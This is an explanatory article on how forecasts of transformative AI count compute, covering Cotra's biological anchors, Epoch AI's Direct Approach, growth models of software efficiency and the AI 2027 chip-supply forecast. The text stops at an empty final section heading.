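# Counting compute in AI progress forecasts: the largest training run, the industry total and research compute

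## What each method counts

Compute is the computing power used to build and run AI systems, and many forecasts of transformative AI are based on projections of it. Transformative AI means AI that would affect the economy and science about as much as the industrial revolution did. A short history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted artificial general intelligence for 2010 based on the number of operations a human brain performs each second. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead used the total number of operations needed to train a model, and later forecasters have mostly used totals too. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer.

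However, forecasters do not all count the same operations when they measure the compute behind AI progress. Suppose that five laboratories each train a large model in the same year, using 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 units of compute, where one unit is 10^26 FLOP. Each laboratory also runs thousands of experiments, which take nine times as much compute as training its finished model, or 90 units in total. Together, the five use another 100 units to answer their customers' queries. These figures are invented, but their proportions roughly follow OpenAI's. According to Denain and Wu (2026), writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the final training runs for OpenAI's released models made up about a tenth of its development compute spending in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's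 2025 compute was split about evenly between development and serving users.

| Count | What goes into it | In the example | What a forecaster uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | The biggest run behind a released model, whichever laboratory did it | 3 | The year in which one project can train a big enough model |
| Industry aggregate | Everything the five laboratories computed | 200 | The supply from which any run must come |
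| R&D compute | All model development, final runs included | 100 (90 without the final runs) | The speed at which algorithms improve |

Every figure in the table is a correct sum, but the highest is more than sixty times the lowest. The largest training run means the largest to date, which may not be the newest model's. OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT before GPT-5, but Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

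### What the chips do

Training begins with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Post-training then fits the model to particular uses, often by reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's successful attempts at tasks. Developers increasingly seek gains from post-training, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's article on the international expert report of that name. Denain and Wu include both stages in the final training run, which produces the version of a model that a company releases. Where a company has released both a base model and a fine-tuned descendant, they count the base only once.

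Laboratories use a good deal of compute before the final training run. They test ideas at small and medium scale (people in the industry call some of these trials "derisking runs"), generate synthetic data, do basic research and train models they never release. All of this is experiment compute. R&D compute includes experiment compute and final runs, but excludes the inference compute used to run finished models for customers.

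The line between a trial and a training run is blurred, and outsiders cannot tell from the accounts where it falls. Reports of OpenAI's 2024 spending listed training and research compute separately, but Epoch AI did not know how the company distinguished them, so it combined the two. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assigned 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs, 20% to synthetic data and 4% to research experiments. On those figures, training runs took about 60% of R&D compute, compared with the tenth that Denain and Wu report. Some of that gap must reflect disagreement about the facts, but some seems to come from definitions, since Dean counts efforts to scale up to the next generation as training, while the Epoch figure covers only runs that led directly to a release.

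### From compute to a date

A forecaster gets a date by finding the year in which the projected supply of compute passes the requirement. Cotra asked when the compute needed to train a transformative model would come within reach of a single development project. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, the requirement is the compute that training such a model would take with 2020 algorithms. She estimated it using several analogies with the brain. One uses the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32, and another uses all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. For the supply, she projected cheaper chips, a growing willingness to spend and better algorithms.

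The interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023 has the same structure, written as one inequality. It multiplies the dollars spent on a training run by the operations that a dollar buys to get what Epoch calls physical FLOP, then multiplies that by a factor for algorithmic improvement to get effective FLOP. In each simulated future, transformative AI arrives when effective FLOP exceeds the requirement. Epoch draws the uncertain quantities at random many times, and the probability of arrival by a given year, such as 2040, is the share of simulated futures in which transformative AI has arrived by then.

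When supply grows by a constant factor each year, the arithmetic is short:

years to wait = log(requirement ÷ present supply) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A thousandfold gap takes three years to close if compute grows tenfold a year, and six years if it grows 3.2-fold a year. Doubling the requirement adds less than four months at tenfold growth. A forecast can therefore be off by years if the growth rate is wrong, but only by months if a compute level is wrong by a factor of two.

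Instead of using the brain, the AI Futures Project extrapolates AI systems' time horizon to infer how much compute a given level of ability will take. Time horizon is the length of task an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. As before, the forecast date is when projected compute reaches the requirement.

### Stocks of chips and flows of operations

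A data centre holds a stock of chips. A training run is an amount of work that those chips do over weeks or months. Forecasters give the stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak computing speed, and Dean puts that speed at a round 10^15 operations a second. Chips at work fall well short of their peak, because they wait for data, for each other and for people to fix things, so the conversion also needs a utilisation rate. For 1 million H100-equivalents over one year at 40% utilisation:

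1,000,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP

The same calculation for 250,000 H100-equivalents at 30% utilization gives 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, close to Dean's figure of 2.5 × 10^27 for OpenAI in 2024.

The main uncertainty here is utilisation. For the Chinese companies in their sample, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% in pre-training and less in reinforcement learning. At 20%, the million chips yield only half as much compute. Fast growth is another source of error. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled during 2025. If it grew smoothly, the average capacity over the year was a little more than half the December level, so multiplying December capacity by twelve months would give nearly twice the true total for the year.

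Spending is also a poor proxy for operations. Failed jobs, debugging and idle time between trials leave chips less busy during experiments than during final runs, so Denain and Wu warn that a dollar of experiments may buy fewer FLOP than a dollar of final training.

A single training run uses part of the chip stock for part of the year. Dean estimates that OpenAI could have used about 100,000 H100s for one four-month pre-training run in 2024, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and probably not more, because its other chips were in data centres without good enough connections. Estimates of the stock depend on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware, while Google and Meta own far more than their frontier laboratories use. Epoch AI's median estimates of the chips in use at five frontier laboratories in December 2025 add up to about 6.1 million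 H100-equivalents, covering research, training and inference. An industry total could equally mean every AI chip in the world, or only the chips those five laboratories use for R&D.

### Effective compute

Better algorithms and data let a laboratory reach the same capability with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines software efficiency, written A, as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability. One measure it offers is the training compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That compute fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by this measure.

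Effective compute is A times C, where C is the training compute of the run and A is the efficiency of training methods relative to a base year, when A equals 1. When A has reached 10, a run of 10^27 FLOP gives the result that 10^28 FLOP would have given with base-year methods. If C quadruples in a year and A triples, effective compute grows twelvefold.

The multiplication assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach and co-workers that pre-training progress is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for models at frontier scale. If these estimates are right, A depends on C, and a single yearly figure for software progress is an approximation that overstates progress for small runs.

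### The ideas equation

Compute also goes into A, through research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe this with a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

On the left, dA/dt is the improvement in software efficiency per unit of time, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". E is research input, which Whitfill and colleagues take to be experiment compute alone. The exponent λ (lambda) is the parallelisation penalty. At λ = 1, twice as much simultaneous research brings twice the progress. At λ = 0.5 it brings only 1.4 times as much, as one would expect if projects overlap or need each other's results before they can go on. The exponent β (beta) stands for how fast new ideas become harder to find, and its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

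growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is above zero, a laboratory that never increases its research effort improves by a smaller percentage each year. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same E produces.

The long-run result follows in two steps. Write gA and gE for the growth rates of A and E, take logarithms of the line above and differentiate with respect to time:

growth rate of gA = λ × gE − β × gA

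When gA is high the right side is negative and gA falls. When gA is low the right side is positive and it rises. It settles where the two terms cancel:

gA = (λ/β) × gE

Software efficiency therefore eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research input. These are logarithmic rates, so if E triples every year, A triples when the ratio is 1 and grows 1.7-fold when it is 0.5. Whitfill and colleagues say the adjustment has a half-life of months while compute grows as fast as it has. The half-life lengthens if compute growth slows. Near the steady path, it is roughly ln 2 ÷ (λ × gE), or six months if E quadruples yearly and λ is 1, and a year if λ is 0.5.

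If a forecaster counts the experiments of five equal laboratories instead of one, E is five times larger in every year, past and future. This doesn't change the projection, because the forecaster fits the constant of proportionality to past progress, and the fitted constant absorbs the factor of five. The projection changes only if the two versions of E grow at different rates. A real one-off doubling of research, by contrast, eventually raises A by a factor of 2^(λ/β), after which A grows at its old rate again.

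Past growth rates also give only the ratio λ/β, not λ itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate an equivalent ratio of about 1, based on software efficiency and research effort both tripling each year. Their measure of research effort combines human researchers, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs AI systems doing research, each weighted by its share of spending. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out of their main model, which rules out by assumption a runaway in which AI systems keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips. The omission matters less for ordinary slowdowns. When they add human staff, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

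### Where an industry's compute enters

The compute an industry uses for a single training run belongs in C. Cotra's requirement is for one run by one project. Forecasters can't add up rival laboratories' runs and use the total as C unless the laboratories have pooled their chips for one run, because five models trained with 10^26 FLOP each are not equivalent to one model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

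Dean treats the industry total as the supply that limits the largest training run. In the projection for July 2025 to February 2026, the world has 18 million H100-equivalents, and the leading company uses 9% of them and devotes 40% of that share to training. That leaves about 650,000 for the run, enough for about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The result depends as much on the leading company's share as on the world total.

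And it can enter as E, the research input that improves A. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE both have this channel, as the AI Futures Project describes them: experiments and automated research raise software efficiency, which then multiplies training compute. Compute appears twice in such a model, and with the long-run result above, the growth rate of effective compute is

gC + (λ/β) × gE

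where gC is the growth rate of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute. Both terms then follow the total, and one series is enough for the whole forecast. If the shares drift, C and E need separate projections. E also needs a decision about whose experiments belong in it, which turns on spillover, the part of one laboratory's research that also raises the software efficiency of another.

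## Counting only the largest training run

A forecaster who counts only the largest training run doesn't have to decide whose experiments matter. The case for this count is that a model's capability depends on the compute and algorithms that went into it, so the compute from rival firms' runs shouldn't be added together.

Scaling laws put numbers on this. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error (its loss) to its size and its training data. Epoch AI uses one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

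L = L₀ + a ÷ N^0.34 + b ÷ D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and a and b are constants. L₀ is the error that would remain however large the model became. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer splits extra compute between model size and data in the best way, the avoidable error, L − L₀, falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is the training compute of that one run. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the avoidable error if it all goes into one run, but none if it is split into ten separate runs of the original size.

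Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* extends the argument from loss to progress in general. It holds that the availability of useful compute matters more than any other factor, and that performance on most broad measures is fairly predictable over short periods. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report offers some historical support, noting that researchers had proposed many of deep learning's successful algorithms decades before they had enough compute to make them work.

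Single runs are also easier to document than research budgets. An outsider can estimate a run's compute from the model's size and data, or from the number of chips and the weeks they ran, whereas Epoch AI could not separate training from research in reports of OpenAI's spending. The public record is still incomplete, because Cotra's forecast concerns the largest run that anyone has completed, published or not. She guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased or proprietary run was two to eight times the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system. If compute grows tenfold a year, a factor of eight equals about eleven months of growth.

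Counting only the largest training run would fail if developers could reach transformative AI without one enormous run. Karnofsky suggests in *Forecasting transformative AI* that firms might build many specialised systems for different parts of the economy and later combine them to automate science.

### Cotra's requirement

Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one model whose many running copies would together be transformative. She spread 90% of her probability over six biological analogies, or anchors, and kept 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's summary.

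| Anchor | What the training compute should match | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-like model with feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-like model with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
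| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-like model with feedback after weeks or years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assumed for the evolution anchor that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. Her raw figure for the lifetime anchor was about 10^27 FLOP. She raised it because engineers' first designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and because the raw figure implied a substantial chance that a training run of AlphaStar's size would already have been transformative.

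The three neural network anchors have 65% of the weight. To build them, Cotra began with the computation a brain performs in a second. Karnofsky explains that she allowed for a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case digital brains are less efficient. She then used scaling laws to estimate how many training examples such a model would need.

The last part is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next sentence gets feedback within seconds, while one that learns only from whether a research project succeeded may get none for a year. The short, medium and long ranges have midpoints of about half a minute, nine hours and one year of a person's thinking time. Multiplying compute per second by the number of examples and the seconds per example gives the compute requirement.

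Cotra named effective horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, and according to Karnofsky it was also the part that technical reviewers disputed most. In his example, a model trained to write a good next sentence can write a whole essay by repeating that step, so long tasks may not need long-horizon training. Effective horizon length therefore differs from the time horizon of a finished AI system.

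### One path to the crossing

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the values Cotra chose for her three supply trends (the price of compute, spending on one training run, and software) and quotes her reasons.

Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years and to level off after falling a millionfold. For spending, she assumed a $1 billion run in 2025 and then estimated what a large technology company could afford by 2040. Such companies held $50–100 billion in cash and could perhaps borrow up to half their market value, which was near $1 trillion. They might therefore put hundreds of billions of dollars into one project. Cotra thought a whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run, which left about $100 billion for the run.

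Her forecast thus deducts the cost of experiments from the budget. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on development compute in 2024, which corresponds to the top of her range even before salaries are included.

Growth from $1 billion to $100 billion implies a doubling roughly every two years. After 2040, she let growth slow until spending reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. For software, she assumed the compute requirement would halve about every two to three years, depending on the anchor.

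The table below uses the medium-horizon anchor as an example because it has the most weight. It assumes that spending doubles every two years and that the requirement starts at 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years. For 2025, it uses Cotra's revised 2022 estimate of 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar.

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the run | $1bn | $5.7bn | $32bn | $181bn |
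| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 6.1 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| Largest run, FLOP | 3.8 × 10^27 | 8.6 × 10^28 | 1.9 × 10^30 | 4.4 × 10^31 |
| Requirement, FLOP | 5.3 × 10^33 | 9.4 × 10^32 | 1.7 × 10^32 | 2.9 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the requirement is about 1.4 million times the supply, a gap of 20.4 doublings. The three trends narrow the gap by 1.4 doublings a year (0.5 from spending, 0.4 from hardware and 0.5 from software), so supply meets the requirement 14.6 years later, in the second half of 2039. Cotra's model starts with spending doubling every 2.5 years rather than every two, which would add about a year. Her 2022 figure for FLOP per dollar includes three corrections to the 2020 report, for a better chip, bulk discounts and higher utilisation. Without them, supply would meet the requirement two to three years later.

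Cotra's full distribution had a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The median is later than the date on this path because the long-horizon and evolution anchors require far more compute, the remaining 10% of the probability lies beyond every anchor, and spending growth slows after 2040. She put the probability that a project could afford the compute at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She thought the early figures were probably too high, because regulation or other bottlenecks could intervene, and the later ones too low, because researchers would have found other routes by then. She released the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that the numbers were still in flux.

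### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses text instead of the brain to set the requirement. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked how much training a model would need before a trained expert could no longer tell its work from a human's.

In the scaling law that the method uses, L₀ represents the unpredictability of human writing, and the rest of the loss, the excess, measures how far the model's text departs from human text. Each token, or word fragment, gives an ideal judge a small amount of evidence in proportion to the excess loss. If the excess halves, the judge needs about twice as many tokens to be confident. The forecaster chooses how long the text must fool the judge, which determines the permitted excess loss, and then uses the scaling law to calculate the compute required.

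Epoch AI set the length with an internal poll, using the length of a scientific paper as a guide. The poll's 80% interval ran from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. People are worse judges than an ideal statistician, so Epoch AI added a slowdown factor, the ratio of the tokens a human needs to the tokens the statistician needs. Its median was 53, and its 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. Epoch AI considered this factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

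The compute requirement depends heavily on the slowdown factor, because excess loss falls so slowly with compute that halving it takes about ninety times as much. With the central exponents of the scaling law, lowering the slowdown factor from 290 to 10 raises the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach doesn't use biological comparisons such as nematodes and genomes, but its requirement is hardly more certain than Cotra's.

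Barnett and Besiroglu describe their method as finding an upper bound on the compute required, because developers may discover a way to automate scientific reasoning that takes less compute than imitating scientists' prose. Epoch AI's forecast accounts for this by moving the requirement towards 10^25 FLOP, about the size of the largest run at the time, so a requirement of 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. The forecast also shifts probability away from compute levels that developers had already reached without producing transformative AI.

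The supply side resembles Cotra's. Epoch AI started from a 2023 training run that cost $61 million, which at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar comes to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It capped spending on a run at an uncertain share of world output, with an 80% interval equivalent to roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. For software, it took the rate of progress in computer vision, about 2.5-fold a year, multiplied it by a factor from another internal poll, and let progress level off at a limit.

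The median arrival date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025, 57% by 2030 and 90% by 2084. Epoch AI presented these results as an extrapolation, not as its considered view. Its framework article includes its author's own estimate, which also took other considerations into account, of a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

### Where rival laboratories go

Both methods use only the largest value from any laboratory. In the earlier example of five laboratories, the count would still be 3 units if the four smaller ones closed. A rival that trains a near-copy of the leader's model adds nothing to the count, so the forecaster doesn't need to estimate how much training the industry duplicates.

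Rivals' research still contributes through the software trend. Cotra took her trend mainly from Hernandez and Brown, who in 2020 retrained six open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match the 2012 model AlexNet. The most recent needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Several research groups had developed those classifiers, and the trend captures only the net result of their useful experiments, failures and repetitions of each other's work.

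This is convenient as long as research keeps growing as it did in the past. Cotra's software trend depends only on the date, so it would stay the same if every laboratory doubled its experiments or a recession halved them. In the ideas equation, slower growth in research input eventually slows growth in software efficiency.

If software progress in the example stopped in 2030, the crossing would move from 2039 to about 2045. Someone using Cotra's model could enter that assumption by hand, but a cut to research budgets would not produce it automatically. The same is true of the Direct Approach, which Epoch AI contrasts with models that explain investment and software progress from economic causes, such as Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's framework.

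One reviewer of Cotra's draft saw this flexibility as its great strength and argued that everyone's timelines should be variations on her model. For example, someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the software trend with a forecast of data collection. But the important prediction then comes from the reasoning behind the new trend, and the framework only turns it into a date.

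### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, with 80 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts. Some of the questions were close enough to the inputs of Cotra's model that Hadshar put the answers into it.

| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | XPT superforecasters, median, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
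| FLOP per dollar at the start | 3.8 × 10^18 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest run at the start | $1bn | $35m |
| Years for spending on a run to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the requirement to halve | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

With the superforecasters' numbers and Cotra's requirement, the median moved from 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100. Slower growth in spending caused more of the delay than any other input. Cotra had estimated what companies would eventually be able to spend and worked backwards, while many of the tournament's forecasters took current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some also expected AI systems to become modular, so single runs would stay small even as total spending rose.

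Parts of the comparison are inexact. The tournament asked for the retail price of a chip, but Cotra assumed the discounts that large buyers get, which explains most of the gap in FLOP per dollar. The software question covered only image classification. The superforecasters also didn't accept the model's conclusions. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median was 3.75%, for an event defined as world output at least 15% above any earlier year's.

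By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run had already passed the $35 million that superforecasters expected for 2024, though it was still less than a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2025. Software was the only input for which the superforecasters predicted faster progress than Cotra did, and progress later turned out to be faster than Cotra had forecast.

### Which assumption failed

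In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Scott Alexander (2026) revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a comparison John Crox made in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of compute, but she had assumed software progress of about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%. Alexander puts the expected growth in effective compute at 3.6-fold a year and the actual growth at 10.7-fold.

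Hernandez and Brown's data implied that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow, well-defined benchmark, and she expected progress towards a transformative model to be harder. But Alexander cites later research which found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks, where researchers have not yet made the easy gains. Cotra's adjustment explains only part of the error, because even a 16-month halving time means growth of 1.7-fold a year, far below 3.0.

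It is less clear that software was almost the whole problem. Software accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in logarithms, if we use Alexander's totals. But the post-2025 growth rates in Cotra's report multiply to only about 2.5-fold a year, and software explains a little over half of the shortfall against that baseline. Compute explains the rest. It grew 3.6-fold a year on Epoch AI's figures, partly because developers trained for longer, a factor Cotra had left out.

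Cotra wrote that she spent less time on software than on any other main component. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed this out in his criticism of the report, and argued more generally that an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the forecast was overconfident because Cotra used single values for the price and software trends instead of distributions. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median of 2026.

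### Whether corrected inputs rescue the framework

Alexander defends the model's structure as sound and says one or two wrong numbers spoiled the result. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the model, it gave 2030. Davidson's version kept Cotra's method of setting the requirement, and so did Epoch AI's GATE model, according to the AI Futures Project.

The medium-horizon example gives a similar answer. Changing only the software rate, to threefold a year starting in 2020, moves the crossing from 2039 to the start of 2031. This path needs a software gain of nearly 180,000-fold, so it also requires lifting the cap of about a thousandfold that Cotra set for this anchor. Correcting the compute figures as well moves the crossing only to mid-2030. The corrected path starts from the Direct Approach's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and grows compute 3.6-fold a year, but the smaller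 starting run offsets most of the faster growth. If software instead improves 2.5-fold a year, close to the rate implied by the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues report between 2019 and 2026, the date is 2031.

The arithmetic therefore supports Alexander, but it mainly tests the growth rates and barely tests how much compute transformative AI requires. At these rates, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's 10^28 FLOP in early 2024 and transformative AI did not follow, which is evidence against that anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5% weight. Effective compute reaches the short-horizon anchor's median requirement in 2028, the genome anchor's in 2029 and the long-horizon anchor's near the end of 2032. When effective compute grows more than tenfold a year, a requirement 100,000 times larger adds only about five years. Almost any anchor in the middle of the table gives a date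 around 2030, so agreement with other current forecasts is weak evidence for the anchors.

Spending is a more immediate constraint. The mid-2030 crossing needs a run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years from the Direct Approach's 2023 level, that run would cost about $100 billion, the amount Cotra expected a company to pay in 2040. The run needed for the long-horizon date would cost more than $1 trillion, well above her cap.

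The requirement may also have the wrong starting date. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays an objection from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated that machine learning is about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, but the forecast applies the result to 2020 algorithms and counts software progress from then on. Moving the starting date by twenty years shifts the crossing by about seven years at Cotra's growth rates and about nine at the corrected ones.

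Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new paradigm that no one could express as a steady gain in efficiency. In an earlier article, *Biological Anchors*, Alexander mentions that Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. In his retrospective, Alexander says Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but finds no such paradigm shift so far. The nearest candidate is test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to work out an answer, which coincided with faster growth in time horizons around 2024. Alexander thinks its effect is too small to matter over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. Test-time compute is still a problem for counting only the largest training run, because two systems built on the same run can differ in ability if one computes for longer before it answers.

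## Adding up compute across the industry

Test-time compute is easier to include if a forecaster starts from all the chips in the industry. Companies can use the same chips to train models, run research experiments or answer users' questions, so the forecaster estimates the total compute and then decides how to divide it among these uses.

Physical limits make this total easier to predict than any one company's plans. According to Dean, TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for making AI processors, and SK Hynix in South Korea has about 60% of the market for the fast memory they need. A new semiconductor factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production, according to *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's paper on its economic model of AI automation. A forecaster can therefore estimate an upper limit on next year's chip supply, even if laboratories keep their training runs secret.

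The industry total also matters for algorithms, because ideas spread. Once adopted, a better training method can improve the output of every existing chip, whereas a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. If every laboratory soon learns what the others have found, the leader's algorithms depend on research everywhere, and a forecaster who counts only the leader's experiments leaves out most of that research.

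### Three different totals

An industry total can mean all the AI chips in the world, the chips that frontier laboratories use, or only the chips they use for R&D. The table uses Dean's estimates for the end of 2024.

| Total | What it includes | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | Every user, including cloud customers and recommendation systems | 8.5 million |
| Frontier laboratories | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI developers at Google and Meta | About 1.8 million |
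| Frontier R&D | The same five, without the compute that serves users | About 1.2 million |

Dean's world total includes chips that are at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. Google and Meta owned a third of that total, but he estimated that they used only about 30% of their chips to develop advanced AI and most of the rest to recommend content to users. The second row adds up the shares he gives for the five developers: 5% of the world's chips for OpenAI, 4% for Anthropic, 2% for xAI, 6% for Google and 4% for Meta. Chinese developers would add another two or three percentage points. The last row applies his estimate of OpenAI's internal split to all five, which is a rough assumption. With the even split that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, the figure in that row would be 0.9 million.

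These totals can grow at very different rates. Dean expected Google's share of the world's chips to fall from 21% to 18% by the end of 2027, while the share used by Google's AI developers rose from 6% to 16%, because the company would move most of its chips to AI development. Adding owners' chips to users' chips would also count some chips twice, since Microsoft owns many of the chips that OpenAI rents.

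A forecaster estimating the largest possible training run needs the world total. The frontier R&D total is a better measure of the research input E in the ideas equation, because chips that rank posts on Facebook don't make training more efficient.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast of April 2025 starts with chip factories and works towards the leading company's training runs. He first estimated how quickly chips would improve, and expected the R200, Nvidia's main chip for 2027, to be about six times as fast as the H100. The R200 would use about 2.4 times as much silicon, so performance per unit of area would rise only 2.5-fold in three years, or 1.35-fold a year. Epoch AI had measured the same rate in past data.

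Dean then estimated how quickly production would grow. Silicon wafers were plentiful. In 2023, AI chips took up at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines, and even if output doubled every year, they would need only about 40% by 2027. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the process that connects a processor to its memory. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity 1.6-fold a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow at the same rate. Dean thought raw capacity in both industries would double each year, since both had expanded 2.5-fold in 2024. He divided the factor of two by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make, which gave growth of about 1.65-fold a year.

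Multiplying the two rates gives the growth in new computing capacity:

1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25-fold a year

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the average new chip (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chips produced, in H100-sized units | 5.5m | 9m | 16m | 25m |
| New capacity, H100-equivalents | 5m | 11m | 25m | 60m |
| World stock at year end, H100-equivalents | 8.5m | 18m | 40m | 100m |

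The multiplication gives the growth rate of each year's new chips, not of the total stock. The two rates stay close because old chips soon make up a small part of the stock. At 2.25-fold growth, more than half of the world's capacity is less than a year old. In 2027, new chips provide 60 million of the 100 million H100-equivalents.

The forecast depends heavily on Dean's judgement that suppliers would beat their plans. If he had kept TSMC's figure of 1.6 and made the same deduction for difficulty, new capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year, and three years of growth would multiply it by 6 instead of 11. The forecast also depends on the world spending $1 trillion on AI data centres in 2027, up from $270 billion in 2024. Dean expected a wafer shortage after 2027 to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year. At the old rate of chip improvement, new capacity would then grow only 1.7-fold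 a year.

The leading company grows faster than the world stock because its share rises. Dean used OpenAI as the example and projected that its share would go from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. He expected Microsoft and Amazon to build data centres for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the leading company to buy about 6% of the world's AI compute for itself. Smaller users in the United States and elsewhere would fall from 41% of the total to 22%. His summary gives the leader's share a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year:

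2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4-fold a year

In his section on training runs he used 1.4 instead, which lowers the result to about 3.2. After three years, the leader has 39 times its original compute at the higher rate and 31 times at the lower one.

A third of the leader's growth, measured in logarithms, comes from its rising share of the world's chips, which can't keep rising at this rate. A company with 20% of the chips would have all of them within four years if its share grew 1.5-fold a year. Once the share levels off, the leader can grow only as fast as the world stock, just as wafer shortages begin to slow the stock's growth.

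The last step divides the leader's chips among its activities. Dean projected that training runs would take 40% of them until 2026 and 20% by late 2027, while experiments would rise from 4% to 35%. Training would grow from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 3 million, and experiments from 10,000 to more than 5 million. That shift depends on the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI systems take over much of the research. He called his production and distribution figures informed forecasts but described this split as a best guess, so the figures for training and experiments are less reliable.

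### The Full Takeoff Model

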